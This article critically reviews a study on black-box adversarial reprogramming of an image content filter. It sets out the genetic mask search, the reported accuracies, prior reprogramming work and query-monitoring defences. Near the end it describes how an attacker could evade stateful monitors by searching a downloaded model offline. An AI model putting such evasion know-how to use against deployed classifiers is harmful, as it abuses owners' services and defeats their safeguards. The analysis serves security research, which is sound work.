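The idea goes back to Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. They made six ImageNet classifiers count squares. They put a small picture containing one to ten squares in the centre of a larger image and surrounded it with a frame of computed colours that was the same for every picture. The first ten ImageNet labels stood for the ten possible counts, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

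Let x be the small picture on an otherwise empty image, P the frame, and h(y) the ImageNet label that stands for the right answer y. The search looks for the P that maximises

log Pr(h(y) | x + P)

on average over many pictures. A universal perturbation is also one fixed change to every input, but here the answer has to vary with the picture. That would be impossible with a linear model, whose output would be v·x + w·P for some fixed weights v and w. The second term is the same for every picture, so the frame could only push all the answers in one direction. In a real network, the frame can change how later layers process the picture in the middle.

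The reprogrammed networks counted squares with 98% to almost 100% accuracy, read handwritten digits with 95% to 98%, and classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 59% to 69%. Adversarial training gave the one network tested almost no protection. Elsayed and colleagues needed the weights to compute the frame, but Cerreta and Costa assume an attacker who can only submit pictures and see the outputs.

### Searching for a mask

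Cerreta and Costa's program divides the image into rectangles and changes each one, for example by brightening it, tinting it or distorting it slightly. The complete set of changes is called a mask. To find a good one, the program uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of 32 masks over many generations:

- Apply every mask to 400 pictures from each of the two groups, and submit the results to the classifier.
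- Give each mask a fitness score based on the classifier's answers.
- Keep the best four masks, and make 28 new ones by combining and randomly altering masks that scored well.

Every 50 generations, the program replaces a fifth of the pictures so that the masks don't become too specialised. The fitness of a mask is

‖(μ_A, μ_B)‖ − 0.02·Z,

where μ_A is the classifier's average confidence in the label standing for group A on pictures of that group, and μ_B is the same for group B. Z grows with the complexity of the mask. The paper doesn't specify which norm the bars stand for. If it is the ordinary Euclidean length, a mask that sends every picture to one label can score 1, while a mask with an average confidence of 0.65 for both groups scores only 0.92. The search would then sometimes favour a useless mask.

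The program also alters some rectangles more often than others, using a map of which pixels matter most to the classifier. The method cited for making this map normally requires gradients, and therefore access to the classifier's weights. An attacker without the weights would have to estimate the map or compute it on a substitute model.

### Letters and faces

The first target was a small digit classifier, which had to tell handwritten As from Bs by answering "4" for A and "8" for B. On 2,000 letters, the best mask gave a balanced accuracy of 96.45%, the average of 97.9% for A and 95.0% for B. An A looks rather like a 4 and a B like an 8, so the classifier might have separated many of them without a mask, but Cerreta and Costa don't report that comparison.

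The second target was the filter, a vision transformer from Falcons.ai. The faces came from UTKFace, a public collection labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, and the search could use about 7,000 of them for each task. The table gives the accuracy of three separate searches and of a weighted vote among the three resulting masks.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or white | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
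| 25 or younger, or over 25 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Male or female | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The published counts add up to 500 test faces per run, although the text mentions 1,000. Even with 500, guessing would rarely score above 0.55, so all these results are better than chance. But again there is no figure for unmasked faces. The filter gives a probability as well as a label, so an attacker might do nearly as well by setting a cut-off on that probability, without altering the faces. Ethnicity may have been the easiest task because skin colour shows directly in the pixels.

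Cerreta and Costa attribute the attack to biases the filter has learned. In 12 searches on ethnicity, the masks always led the filter to label white faces "nsfw". Cerreta and Costa suggest that the unsafe pictures in the filter's training data may have shown mostly white people, though they say this needs further study. However, in the fitness function given in the paper, the attacker decides beforehand which label stands for which group. If the program worked that way, all 12 searches would have given white faces the same label regardless of any bias.

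A working mask wouldn't prove that a model had learned a bias. Elsayed and colleagues had little success reprogramming most untrained networks, but *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) showed that networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can be reprogrammed to read digits if their normalisation layers start with suitable values. Englert and Lazić's frames were much more detailed than Cerreta and Costa's masks, though, so a coarse mask may depend more on what a model has learned.

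### Is it a backdoor?

Nobody planted anything in this filter, so it has no backdoor in the usual sense. The mask doesn't meet Tao and colleagues' broader definition either, because that definition allows only one target label and the mask must make the filter give two groups of faces different labels. The attacker supplies every masked face and is the only person who reads the result as an ethnicity, so the attack doesn't cause wrong answers for anyone else's pictures.

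Cerreta and Costa use "backdoor" for any secondary task that an attacker runs on a victim's model. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes a planted attack of this kind. A model that counted the faces in a photograph also learned to identify four particular people when one special pixel was off. It identified them with 62% accuracy and still counted faces with 87% accuracy. Planting the backdoor let the attacker use a one-pixel trigger and choose whom to recognise. The masks used on the untampered filter cover the whole picture, and the attacker is limited to whatever distinctions the filter can be made to draw.

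"Black-box reprogramming" would be a more accurate name for what Cerreta and Costa did. The harm also differs from that of a misread stop sign. The attacker uses the owner's computers without permission, perhaps for something the owner forbids, and the owner may get the blame.

### Earlier attacks without access

The paper's introduction states that, to its authors' knowledge, all existing attacks need some access to a model's internals. This is wrong, and the paper's own survey of related work cites counterexamples. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, describe three families of attack that don't:

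- Transfer attacks compute an adversarial example on a substitute model and try it on the real one.
- Score-based attacks estimate the gradient from the probabilities the model returns.
- Decision-based attacks use only the label, and may need tens of thousands of queries.

A narrower claim, that nobody had given a model a new task without access, is also wrong. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018), which Cerreta and Costa cite, includes a black-box version. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, even reprogrammed commercial services. For a frame with adjustable numbers W and a loss L, they estimated the gradient by averaging

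b · [L(W + βU) − L(W)] / β · U

over several random directions U, where β is a small step and b a scale factor. Each term compares the service's answers before and after a small change to the frame, so it requires no weights.

Tsai and colleagues used this to make two content filters from the company Clarifai recognise autism from brain scans, with 64% to 67% accuracy. One of the filters also learned to grade eye disease, with 71% to 73% accuracy. Each attack took about 12,000 to 26,000 queries and cost $14 to $32. Cerreta and Costa's search can take 32 × 800 × 1,000 queries, or about 26 million, which would have cost roughly $25,000 at Clarifai's prices at the time. They contributed a search for coarse, readable masks, but it is a much more expensive way to get a result that others had already shown to be possible.

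### What the attacker gains

An attacker with 7,000 labelled faces could train a classifier instead. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a small network to recognise gender on the same collection of faces and got 90% accuracy, compared with 64% to 66% for the masked filter. They used more faces, about 18,000, but the accuracy gap is very large. Their training run processed about 550,000 images, counting repeats, while a full mask search sends 26 million through a much bigger network.

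The idea that models learn more than their task requires also comes from Song and Shmatikov's work. They could correctly infer a person's race from the last hidden layer of their gender classifier 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. That attack requires access to the model's internal activity, which a hosted service wouldn't reveal.

Reprogramming can make sense when labelled data are scarce. Tsai and colleagues had only 1,034 brain scans. A reprogrammed ImageNet network got 70% of them right, while the same network retrained in the usual way got 53%. On skin lesions, with 7,800 training images, reprogramming still did better, with 82% against 77%. So it can be worthwhile even with thousands of images, but Cerreta and Costa don't show that it helps with faces, because they didn't compare it with a classifier trained on their 7,000 examples.

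An attacker may not need the black-box method for this filter either. Its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *nsfw_image_detection_26*, offers the model's files under a licence that lets people modify them. The method's remaining advantages are that the attacker gets free computing and can blame somebody else, but the search uses far more computing than training a small classifier would.

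### Whether monitoring would notice

The attack leaves no trace in the filter, but the search sends it many queries. Over 50 generations, the search submits each face about 1,600 times under different masks, many of them closely related. Cerreta and Costa ran the filter on their own computer, at about 1,400 pictures a second, so no service could have noticed the queries. The page for a hosted earlier version, *nsfw_image_detection*, lists 154.8 million runs in total, and a single full search would equal about a sixth of that.

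Query monitoring looks for repetition of this kind. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the approach, in which a service stores past queries and flags new ones that are too similar. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) made it fast enough for large services with *Blacklight*, which stores a fingerprint of each picture, built from hashes of many small pieces. Two nearly identical pictures share most of their hashes. Blacklight detected most of the attacks in their tests within two to six queries. But it relies on attackers making small changes to one starting picture, so two quite different masks on the same face might not match.

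*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest test, using the type of attack that Tsai and colleagues had developed. Its monitor compares each query with the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account and blocks the account if the average distance is too small. Each detection needs 51 queries, so an attack with 51,480 queries allows at most 1,009 detections. The monitor made 980, or 97% of that maximum, and the attacker would have needed a new account after each one. Across all the settings, the monitor made between 83% and 97% of the possible detections. This fell to between 68% and 89% when the attacker first computed the frame on a public model and used the target only to refine it.

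Zheng and colleagues didn't test attackers trying to avoid detection. Such attackers can add random changes to their queries, and a monitor that lowers its similarity threshold to catch them will also flag innocent users, such as someone submitting frames from a security camera. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically. Lee and colleagues reduce the problem by also checking whether the model's scores change over time as they would if each query depended on the previous answers. Their monitor detected up to 100% of attacks, with false alarms on at most 6% of harmless sequences.

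A search of this size would be hard to hide on a hosted service. But an attacker who can download the filter can search privately and then use the finished mask on the hosted copy. That takes one query per face, so there would be no run of near-identical pictures for the monitor to detect.

### The countermeasures

Cerreta and Costa conclude that no existing countermeasure can completely stop their attack. They discuss six but tested only one, in a limited form.

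An owner could audit the filter for differences between demographic groups and retrain it to remove them. Cerreta and Costa point out that the letters experiment worked on a digit classifier with no demographic bias, so retraining might not be enough. The owner could also apply many systematic changes to test pictures and check whether one group's answers shift more than another's, which is close to running the attacker's search first. They consider this check plausible but didn't try it.

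Calibration, which makes a model's confidence scores more realistic, might give the search a weaker signal. The common method Cerreta and Costa cite never changes which label ranks first, so a finished mask would still work. SentiNet would probably miss a mask spread over the whole face, as it would other triggers of that size. Cerreta and Costa acknowledge that query monitoring could make the search much harder, but they didn't run their program against a monitor.

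To test a countermeasure, the researchers slightly shifted, blurred, compressed or brightened the masked faces before the filter processed them. Accuracy fell by at most 2.1 percentage points, which is good evidence that mild changes don't disable a finished mask. But these alterations were fixed, whereas the proposed defence would vary them at random, and none were applied during the search. Random changes would make each fitness score less reliable, but the score is an average over 800 faces, so much of that noise would probably cancel out.
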